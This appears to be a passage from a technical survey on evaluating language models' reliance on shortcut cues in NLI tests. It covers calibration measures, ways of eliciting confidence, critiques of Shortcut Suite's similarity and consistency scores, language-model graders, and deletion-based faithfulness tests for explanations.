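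A has a perfect ECE because its errors in the two groups cancel. On cue-aligned items, it is right 98% of the time with 90% confidence, so it is underconfident by 0.08. On cue-conflicting items, it is right 18% of the time with the same confidence, so it is overconfident by 0.72. All its answers fall in the same bin, where 900 × 0.08 cancels 100 × 0.72. B is overconfident by 0.10 in both groups, so its errors can't cancel.

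C beats A on every measure except ECE on the original mix, where both score zero. Its worst-group accuracy is still 18%, so it relies on the cue as much as A does. But a user who sees C's confidence can tell which answers to distrust. AUROC is the only measure in the table that separates C from A and B by a wide margin on both mixes, because constant confidence can't be used to rank answers.

A shortcut test should therefore report calibration separately for cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items, and state the proportion of each in any overall figure. For small groups, the best summary is the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibration gap. It needs no bins, so it doesn't have the upward bias of ECE, and it shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. However, overconfidence on some items in a group can still cancel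 underconfidence on others.

### Grouping loss and multicalibration

The differences that an average hides have a name, grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study how to estimate it, and give examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers in which it is high. Let c be the model's confidence, q the true probability that a particular answer is right, and r the average of q over all answers with that confidence. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

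Brier = E[(c − r)²] + E[(q − r)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is the squared calibration error. The middle term is the grouping loss, which is high when answers with the same confidence have very different chances of being right. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model reported q exactly.

If every item within a group is equally hard, A's Brier score of 0.09 on the original mix consists of a grouping loss of 0.058 and a remainder of 0.032, with no calibration error. The grouping loss, which comes from treating the two groups alike, is nearly two-thirds of the score. B's score of 0.1375 consists of a calibration error of 0.01 and a remainder of 0.1275, with no grouping loss. C's score consists only of the remainder.

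For a real model q is unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. A simple estimate of that bound is biased upwards, for much the same reason as ECE, and needs a correction. In a shortcut test, the tester already knows which items to separate. Any real difference in accuracy between cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items at the same confidence gives a lower bound on the grouping loss.

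Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, turns the same concern into a requirement. The tester chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. For every group G and every confidence level v, the model should satisfy

|P(right | G, confidence = v) − v| ≤ α

With the two groups in the example, C meets this requirement at any tolerance, B needs a tolerance of 0.10 and A needs 0.72. A tester could add groups defined by label, or by label and cue together, as for worst-group accuracy. The requirement covers only the listed groups, so a model that passes can still be badly overconfident on items with a cue the tester left out.

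### Token probabilities

All these measures need a confidence value for each answer, which can be obtained from a language model in several ways. The first to consider is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). If the answer has several tokens, multiplying their probabilities penalises long answers, so testers often take the geometric mean instead.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks by this measure. Later training on instructions and human feedback makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. In reasoning models, the reasoning often determines the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the final token can be close to 100% even if the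 reasoning is wrong.

Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed, then measured the token probability of those answers after different prompts. The average probability was 15% after the question alone and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answers, which also asked for a confidence figure.

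| Source of confidence | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores had nearly equal ECEs, but they were too high after the original prompt and mostly too low after the bare question. AUROC shows that the order of the answers also changed. Stated confidence ranked answers better than one token score and worse than the other, so a tester could conclude that either source is better, depending on the prompt. The better source changed with the prompt in eight of the 20 combinations under each metric, counting only differences clearly larger than sampling noise.

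The wording of the prompt affected the comparison between stated and token confidence much more than the choice of ECE estimator did. Changing the prompt moved the comparison by 0.287, while replacing ten-bin ECE with any of three alternatives moved it by at most 0.027 on average.

Shortcut tests based on NLI may be less affected by this problem, because the answer is one of a few fixed labels. When Kim and Kang gave the models lettered options, the prompt never changed which source had the better AUROC, but it still had a large effect on ECE for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Kim and Kang recommend reading token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer when a model scores its own answers, and publishing that prompt in full.

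### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any model and needs only one response. This is also the kind of confidence that users see. The main problem is that models use only a small part of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The same paper notes that a measure based on output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does.

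Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found them better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning, and the advantage grew with model size, but they still seldom stated a confidence below 55%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also had high stated confidence.

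They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers minus the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly moved its confidence between a few high values, which corrected the average without separating right answers from wrong ones. This happened because reinforcement learning can only reward values the model produces, and this model almost never produced low ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A proper scoring rule gives accurate confidence the highest expected reward, but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to report it.

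Larger models vary widely. *Confidence Comes from Experience* gives results for stated confidence on three benchmarks:

| Model | ECE, lowest to highest | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.025 to 0.075 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.076 to 0.222 | 0.66 to 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.087 to 0.316 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.117 to 0.391 | 0.62 to 0.79 |

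Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ECE on all three, by a large margin on the two where calibration was harder. On one of those two, Gemini 3.5 Flash had about twice Claude's ECE but a higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.67). Claude's percentages were closer to its accuracy, while Gemini's were a better guide to which answers were wrong. Which of the two models ranks higher there depends on whether a report gives ECE or AUROC.

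Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning improves calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, forcing a model to reason for longer did not necessarily improve its calibration. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Some or all of the improvement from low to standard could be due to better accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate science, and found that the model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with up to 384 tokens. That study measured overconfidence against the experts' confidence rather than against right and wrong answers, so it doesn't directly contradict the others.

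### Agreement over repeated samples

A tester can also ask the same question many times and use the share of responses that give the most common answer. With fixed labels this only requires counting. With free text, the tester also needs a way to judge which answers mean the same thing. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), uses a language model for this.

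They also show that choosing the most common answer and measuring its frequency on the same samples gives too high a figure, because it favours whichever answer came up more often by chance. For example, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up about 62% of ten samples on average, not 50%. Choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its frequency in another avoids this bias. In tests of five commercial models on three benchmarks, this version had a lower calibration error than the models' stated confidence in most cases. The comparison used ECE, so it doesn't establish that agreement between samples is better at identifying wrong answers.

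Agreement has a more basic weakness in shortcut tests. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out that it measures consistency, and that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A model that strictly follows a shortcut will do this on cue-conflicting items. ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" on every HANS item with few-shot prompts, and would probably have done so on nearly every repeat. Its agreement would then be close to 100% on the items where its accuracy was zero. Sampling detects indecision between answers, and a model may show none on the items where the shortcut does most harm.

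None of the three methods is reliably best, so researchers reporting a shortcut test should state which one they used and give the prompt. Developers rarely publish calibration figures to compare with. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

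### Shortcut Suite's Confidence Score

Yuan and colleagues use box plots to report the models' stated confidence on Shortcut Suite. Few other shortcut tests have reported confidence. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, the models' confidence rarely fell below 60% and was often well above their accuracy. This gap was larger on the shortcut sets than on the Standard set.

This is good evidence of overconfidence, but the Confidence Score itself isn't a calibration measure. It measures only how confident the model is, and high confidence is a fault only if accuracy is lower. Yuan and colleagues compare it with accuracy by eye, and report no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram.

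A reader can recover part of the missing information, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 35.3% of the non-entailment items in the Constituent set right with these prompts. If its average confidence on those items was at least 60%, its ECE on them was at least 0.247. A reader would need the individual values to calculate the exact ECE or to tell whether the model was less confident on the items it got wrong.

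The gap between confidence and accuracy can widen just because accuracy falls, so a wider gap doesn't establish Yuan and colleagues' further suggestion that models have "heightened confidence" in the shortcuts. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.3% on the Standard set to 58.3% on Negation. If its confidence had been 90% on both, the gap would have grown from about 9 points to about 32. To show that a cue makes a model more confident, a tester would have to compare the model's confidence on the same pairs with and without the cue. The Negation set would allow this, since it consists of the Standard pairs with a tautology added.

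## Scoring the text of an explanation

A confidence figure can indicate that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show the reasons for the answer. Some shortcut tests therefore also require an explanation and score its text. Testers can compare the explanation with the input, look for contradictions between its steps, or have a language model grade it. These methods evaluate only the text. Faithfulness tests, covered in the next section, check whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

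### Similarity to the input

Shortcut Suite includes a similarity measure called the Semantic Fidelity Score (SFS), which Yuan and colleagues designed to show how well an output preserves the meaning of the source text. They use BERT to turn the prompt and the output into embeddings, long lists of numbers that work like arrows in a space with many dimensions. If u is the embedding of the prompt and v that of the output, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

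SFS = cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means the two arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The table gives the published scores, in percent, for zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts. It also includes the Internal Consistency Score (ICS), a contradiction measure explained below. The SFS column shows each model's lowest and highest score across the Standard set, the two halves of each HANS set, and the other three sets.

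| Model | SFS, range | ICS, Standard | ICS, lexical overlap (entailment / non-entailment) | ICS, Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.5 to 93.3 | 29.0 | 35.3 / 5.3 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4 | 88.7 to 91.8 | 34.7 | 35.3 / 11.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 87.3 to 90.8 | 43.0 | 39.0 / 29.9 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 88.6 to 90.8 | 20.3 | 29.5 / 4.1 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 88.4 to 92.3 | 41.5 | 31.2 / 11.0 | 13.5 |
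| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 90.0 to 91.3 | 33.9 | 42.1 / 6.9 | 25.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 87.7 to 91.2 | 22.9 | 24.5 / 9.5 | 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.2 to 91.2 | 45.5 | 63.9 / 29.4 | 44.4 |

The SFS hardly varies, with 77 of the 80 published values between 87 and 94. Yuan and colleagues report a slight decline on the shortcut sets, but their numbers show little sign of it. Models score lower on a shortcut set than on the Standard set in 37 of 72 comparisons, higher in 32 and the same in three.

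One reason is that the prompt and the output always share a lot of text. The prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis and the three labels, and most explanations repeat them. Gemini-Pro restated both sentences about the manager before wrongly calling them identical, and a correct explanation would have restated them too. An output that only copied the prompt would score 100. The SFS is therefore poorly suited to grading explanations in a test of whether models rely on repeated words.

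Another reason is the way BERT represents text. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in almost all layers of BERT, the vectors for different words point in broadly similar directions, so even random words have an average cosine above zero. This property, called anisotropy, gives unrelated sentences a cosine of 0.4 to 0.7 in models of the BERT family, according to *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026). *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that BERT also places common words closer to the origin than rare ones, so similarity partly reflects how common the words are.

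Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *IsoScore* (2021) sampled 250,000 pairs of word vectors, whereas some earlier work had sampled as few as 1,000, and found much lower average similarity than previously reported. It still scored every model of this type below 0.18 on its own index, where 1 means the vectors use all dimensions evenly. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) notes that a few dominant dimensions could be responsible.

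A tester can measure the baseline by comparing each explanation with the prompt for a different item. If those mismatched pairs score 85, a score of 90 for the correct pairs means little. Yuan and colleagues do not report this baseline.

Even with a baseline, cosine similarity would be weak evidence of whether an explanation is right. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and almost all their words, and that similarity between embeddings depends mainly on topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a different embedding model, SONAR. Two long sentences about grants, identical except that one has "may be" and the other "may very well be", had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98. An explanation with the wrong conclusion could therefore score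 as well as one with the right conclusion.

The embeddings may still contain the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed both images and text, and found that adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The similarity score did not properly capture this shift. A classifier trained on embeddings might therefore detect a reversed conclusion that cosine similarity misses.

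### Contradiction between steps

Yuan and colleagues designed the ICS to detect explanations that contradict themselves. They split each explanation into N steps, c₁ to c_N, the last of which is the answer. An NLI model then estimates the probability that each step contradicts each later one. The explanation passes only if no pair exceeds a threshold of one third:

f(c) = 0 if p_contra(cᵢ, cⱼ) > 1/3 for any i < j, and 1 otherwise

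The ICS is the average of f over all explanations. Most published values are below 50%, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that more than half of the responses are contradictory. But the detector makes mistakes, and a single false alarm is enough to fail an explanation.

An explanation with N steps has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If the detector wrongly flags a consistent pair with probability q, and its errors are independent, a perfectly consistent explanation fails with probability

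1 − (1 − q)^(N(N − 1)/2)

With a 5% false alarm rate, an explanation with four steps (six pairs) fails 26% of the time, and one with seven steps (21 pairs) fails 66% of the time. The sample explanations in the paper have three or four numbered steps plus the answer, or six to ten pairs. With ten pairs, a false alarm rate of 10% would produce an ICS of 35% even if no explanation contradicted itself, which is close to GPT-4's score of 34.7% on the Standard set.

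The detector's errors are probably not independent, because the pairs share steps, so the score may fall more slowly with length than the formula implies. Mistral-7B's results could be an example of the length effect. On the entailment halves of the three HANS sets, it had the highest ICS values in the table (63.9 to 69.2) and the three lowest SFS values. Very short explanations could account for both, but the paper doesn't report their length.

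The false alarm rate could well be high. The threshold of one third is the probability a three-way classifier gives each label when it is completely uncertain, so a pair rated 60% neutral and 35% contradiction counts as a contradiction. The answer is also a difficult "step" to compare with the others because it is a single word. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested methods of detecting made-up statements that need little computing power, and its NLI detector's false alarms on question answering were very short answers such as "two". *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models* (2022) found that its model also had trouble with negations and ungrammatical sentences, both of which are common in Shortcut Suite.

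The detector can also miss contradictions because it compares two steps at a time, and some contradictions only appear when three are taken together. "Everyone who voted was a member", "Ann voted" and "Ann was not a member" can't all be true, although any two of them can be true together.

Since the detector is an NLI model, it may use the shortcuts that the test is meant to detect. *StepGap* (2026) combines an NLI model with a language model to check the steps of answers to complex questions. In some of the 25 errors inspected, the NLI model accepted a step because the step shared words with the evidence. It also raised false alarms on conclusions that drew on several earlier steps, because it checked each step in isolation.

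The rule has another drawback for reasoning models, which often revise earlier steps as they work. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it would fail. *AbductionBench* (2026) avoids this by giving all the steps at once to a language model that acts as the grader. The grader flags a step as conflicting only if a later step contradicts it and the tested model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. Because the grader judges each step separately, a tester can report the share of conflicting steps, which should depend less on the explanation's length than a single pass or fail does.

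*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) offers a simpler check of whether a model's reasoning fits its answer. The researchers removed the conclusion from the reasoning, gave the rest back to the model and asked for an answer. If the answer changed, they counted the reasoning as self-contradictory. This avoids comparing every pair of steps, but a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes fail by chance.

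A language model isn't necessarily better at detecting contradictions. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) placed a contradictory premise in a chain of reasoning, and all five small instruction-tuned models missed it every time. None of the reasoning models reached the benchmark's 95% threshold. The models seem to have treated the task as completing the chain, so a grader explicitly told to look for contradictions might do better. Anyone who uses a small model to detect contradictions should first test it on explanations with planted ones.

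### GPT-4's lowest consistency score

The ICS is hardest to interpret when set against accuracy. These are GPT-4's results with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts:

| Set | Accuracy | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.3 | 34.7 |
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 94.0 | 35.3 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 100.0 | 11.3 |
| Subsequence, entailment | 98.0 | 23.3 |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 61.3 | 23.3 |
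| Constituent, entailment | 96.0 | 42.7 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 94.0 | 18.0 |
| Negation | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Position | 75.2 | 43.7 |
| Style | 69.3 | 28.3 |

GPT-4's ICS was lowest on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap, all of which it got right, and highest on Negation, where its accuracy was lowest. It is hard to believe that GPT-4 contradicted itself in 89% of its explanations for those lexical overlap items, even though a model can reason badly and still get the right answer.

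Seven of the eight models had their lowest ICS on these items, and all eight scored lower on them than on the entailment items of the same set. The exception, Gemini-Pro, scored even lower on two other groups of items, but those two scores are doubtful. The paper gives Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo identical scores on all four Subsequence and Constituent groups, which suggests a copying error.

The detector may be mistaking a correct description of a conflict for a contradiction. For example, one of these items has the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer". A good explanation might say in one step that the lawyer encouraged the actor, and in the next that, according to the hypothesis, the actor encouraged the lawyer. The detector could easily flag those two steps as a contradiction, even though the model is only reporting the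 hypothesis.

*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) provides indirect support. In its experiments, an NLI model predicted contradiction much more often than entailment for claims paired with sentences from irrelevant Wikipedia pages. The model apparently did not detect whether the two texts were about the same thing. A detector with this weakness might also fail to detect that one step describes the premise and another the hypothesis.

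The hypothesis doesn't explain GPT-4's high score on Negation. That set has the same proportion of contradictions as the Standard set, and five of the other seven models scored lower on it than on Standard.

The hypothesis would be fairly easy to check. A tester would record which pair of steps triggered each flag on the non-entailment items, then ask people whether the model had really asserted both. The tester would also remove the steps that only restate an item's premise or hypothesis and recalculate the score, for the entailment items as well, since removing steps raises the score anyway. The hypothesis is right if most flags come from restatements and the difference between the two halves largely disappears, and wrong if people find real contradictions in most of the flagged explanations.

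### Grading by a language model

A language model can also grade an explanation against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. For the item about the manager, the rubric might cover whether the explanation correctly identifies who recommended the bankers and whether it gives any reason beyond the resemblance between the sentences. Because HANS generates its items from templates, a tester could automatically produce such rubric questions and their correct answers.

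The tester must also decide whether to give the grader a reference answer, such as the correct label or an example of a good explanation. Without a reference, the grader has to solve the item itself and may be misled by the same cue as the model it is grading, but a grader that has one may reject a sound explanation that uses different reasoning.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a line of reasoning valid if each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. This standard doesn't depend on matching a reference. They prefer mechanical checks where possible, such as verifying arithmetic or checking a proof. Otherwise they fall back on grading with a rubric, which they advise treating as weaker evidence. Valid reasoning can still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer in some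 other way.

Language-model graders have well-known biases. They often give higher scores to longer answers and to text from their own model family, and when comparing two answers they may favour one because of its position. Testers can swap the order of the answers, check whether scores rise with length and use a grader from a different developer. The length bias is a particular problem if a test also reports the ICS, which gives higher scores to short explanations. The two measures could rank two models in opposite orders because one writes longer explanations, even if their reasoning is equally good.

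How well a grader works depends heavily on the question and the instructions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked models that process images and text whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home", and why. Three people judged whether the image supported an explanation and whether the explanation supported the stated verdict. The table compares several automatic graders with the majority human view. Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes.

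| Question | Judge | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image support the explanation? | CLIP similarity between image and explanation | −0.002 | 50% |
| | GPT-5, checking one fact at a time | 0.100 | 65% |
| | GPT-5, judging the whole explanation | 0.145 | 57% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, with a new rubric and five examples | 0.418 | 80% |
| Does the explanation support the verdict? | NLI model | 0.953 | 98% |
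| | GPT-5 | 0.992 | 99.6% |

CLIP similarity, which compares embeddings much as the SFS does, was no better than chance. GPT-5 was not much better at first. It accepted a reference to "security personnel" although the image showed only people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. Lee and colleagues then rewrote the rubric to separate visible features from guesses, added examples and changed the model. Agreement improved a great deal, but because they made all three changes together, the results can't show which helped most.

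The question about the verdict was much easier, since many explanations state outright whether the image is persuasive, and the human judges almost never disagreed on it. Even so, the NLI model's good result suggests that a shortcut test could make better use of such models by checking once whether the reasoning as a whole supports the answer. This should produce fewer false alarms than comparing every pair of steps.

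Lee and colleagues also tested the improved judge on 300 new explanations. People accepted 96.4% of the explanations that it accepted, and the researchers conclude that it could serve as a conservative screening tool. But people accepted 90.3% of all 300, so there was little room for improvement. The judge agreed with people on 86% of the explanations, less than if it had accepted everything. It rejected 20 of the 29 explanations that people rejected, and 33 that people accepted.

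Such a judge can help people decide which explanations to check, and it costs an estimated 1.7 cents per explanation, compared with 60 cents for three human annotators. But its raw pass rate would be misleading, because it accepted 82% of the explanations while people accepted 90%. A tester needs to make a proper statistical comparison between an automatic judge and people before replacing them with it, which a later section covers.

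### Counting shortcut explanations

A grader can also look for the shortcut in the explanation. Lee and colleagues noticed that models often labeled an image persuasive just because it contained something related to the message. One model predicted that an image would persuade people to make coffee at home because it showed a coffee machine in a kitchen, but human raters had found the image unpersuasive.

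To measure how common this was, they had GPT-6 Astra read the explanation for every positive prediction. It flagged an explanation if the presence of related objects was the main justification and there was no account of how they would persuade anyone. Merely mentioning such objects didn't count. The main measure is

SC-Yes = flagged explanations for positive predictions / all positive predictions

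A second measure, SC-FP, is the same share among false positives, the images that the model wrongly classified as persuasive. The table shows both measures before and after training on explanations written by larger models.

| Model | SC-Yes, before | SC-Yes, after | SC-FP, before | SC-FP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 13.9% | 11.4% | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
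| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.6% | 25.7% | 74.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.5% | 12.6% | 20.3% | 15.8% |

The drop for Phi-3.5-Vision is large enough to be convincing. The smaller changes are less certain, because the judge agreed with human annotations only 90% of the time. For example, a few extra false alarms could produce the rise in Gemma's SC-Yes from 1.8% to 4.4%.

Before training, two models had their explanations flagged slightly more often for false positives than for positive predictions overall, and the other two slightly less often. Flags therefore did little to show which positive predictions were wrong.

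Training also changed which explanations the judge read. Phi-3.5-Vision's precision and recall imply that it classified roughly 70% of the images as persuasive before training and 47% afterwards. A tester should also report flagged explanations as a share of all items, so that a model can't improve its score just by giving fewer positive answers.

The same approach would work for HANS. A grader could read the explanation for every "entailment" answer and count those that rely only on the resemblance between the two sentences. Gemini-Pro's explanation of the item about the manager would be one of them. But the count would miss a model that relied on the resemblance without mentioning it.

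## Testing whether an explanation reveals the shortcut

An explanation is unfaithful if it omits a cue the model relied on, however sensible it sounds. For most answers, nobody can prove such an omission because nobody knows what produced the answer. In a shortcut test, the tester knows the cue and can check whether it changed the answer. If it did, a faithful explanation has to mention or highlight it.

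The tester must first show that the cue affects the model's predictions. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers with a "spurious score". Among images that the model doesn't assign to the cue's class, the score is the share that it does assign to that class once the cue is added. A model that scores above 0.85 counts as relying on the cue, and one that scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counts as normal. The Negation set in Shortcut Suite allows a similar check. If a model changes its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction" when "and green is not red" is added to the end of the hypothesis, the added phrase caused the change. HANS is less convenient for this check, because a tester can't remove the word overlap without rewriting the sentences.

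### Keeping faithfulness apart from plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, and that this can do harm. In their example, a judge sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in it. Systems that learn to write explanations from human examples carry this risk, because their training rewards text that people would write, whether or not it describes the model.

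Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness. If people knew how the model reached its answer, they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with words that people marked as important has the same problem. In the item about the manager, most people would probably mark "near", because it shows that the professor may not have recommended anyone. If the model only matched strings, an explanation would score low for faithfully highlighting the repeated words and high for highlighting "near", which the model didn't use. A planted cue is a better reference because the evidence that it matters comes from an experiment on the model rather than from people's views of how to do the task.

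An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust answers with sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, although none of the highlights would reflect how the model works.

They also identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Shortcuts break this assumption on ordinary data, because a model that matches strings and a model that works out who did what can agree on every cue-aligned item. The second is that a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs reasons about them similarly. The third is that parts of the input contribute to the answer independently. Deletion tests, described next, rely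 on this third assumption.

Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or type of input, instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful. Someone testing for shortcuts could report, for each cue, the share of cue-driven answers whose explanations reveal that cue.

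### Deleting the highlighted words

Some explanations highlight parts of the input instead of describing the reasoning in words. An attribution method scores each word for importance, and the highest-scoring words form the highlight. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, check such highlights by deleting words. Let m(x) be the probability of the model's predicted label on the full input x, and let r be the highlighted words. The two measures follow the probability of that same label:

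comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone are almost enough to produce it. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90 on the item about the manager. The table compares two invented highlights of the premise, with the hypothesis left intact.

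| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the professor recommended the bankers" | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| "near" | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The first highlight is more faithful on both measures and reveals the shortcut, but a careful reader would have chosen the second.

Many attribution methods rank every word, so the test result depends on how many words the tester deletes. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in probability, counting the untouched input as a drop of zero. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, the average drop is 0.31. A deletion curve plots the probability against the share of words deleted.

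They compared three attribution methods with random scores. Attention uses the weights the model gives to words, the gradient method estimates how sensitive the output is to each word, and LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on altered inputs. The table gives results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, an NLI dataset in which people marked the important words. The area under the precision-recall curve measures agreement with those marks, and higher is better.

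| Dataset and method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI, attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI, gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI, LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
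| e-SNLI, random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention agreed best with people, but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest had the largest effect on the model. A tester who scored only agreement with people would have picked the wrong method for finding a shortcut. On e-SNLI, attention had worse sufficiency than random scores, which shows why a report needs the random baseline. LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its explanations from how the model's output changes when the input is altered, which is much the same as what the test measures.

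The human marks in e-SNLI also depend on the instructions. For neutral pairs, annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis, so nobody could have marked "near" in the premise of the item about the manager.

Some researchers use the same names for different measures. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) count changes of answer instead of changes in probability. Their sufficiency is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same when the model sees only the highlight, so higher values are better, whereas in ERASER lower values are better. They also make every method delete the same number of words, because longer highlights would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

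Sun and colleagues' study includes explanations that highlight pairs of words or phrases, one from each sentence. These suit HANS better than single words do, because the cue is a resemblance between two sentences. With BERT and BART, a similar language model, pairs of phrases scored best on sufficiency and single words scored best on comprehensiveness. They also found a trade-off between comprehensiveness and plausibility, so explanations that score higher on one may score lower on the other.

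### Strange inputs and saturated scores

Deleting the repeated words from the example leaves the premise "The manager near". The model has probably seen few premises like that in training, so its probability could fall because the text is strange rather than because the deleted words mattered. Replacing the words with a neutral filler doesn't entirely solve the problem. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues, uses definitions that reset deleted features to a baseline value, which the tester still has to choose.

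Another method, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with the same share of features removed. The altered inputs then resemble the training data, but the retrained model may use different cues from the original. If the tester added the cue to a normal input, it is simpler to delete the cue. For example, deleting the whole tautology from a Negation item restores a natural sentence.

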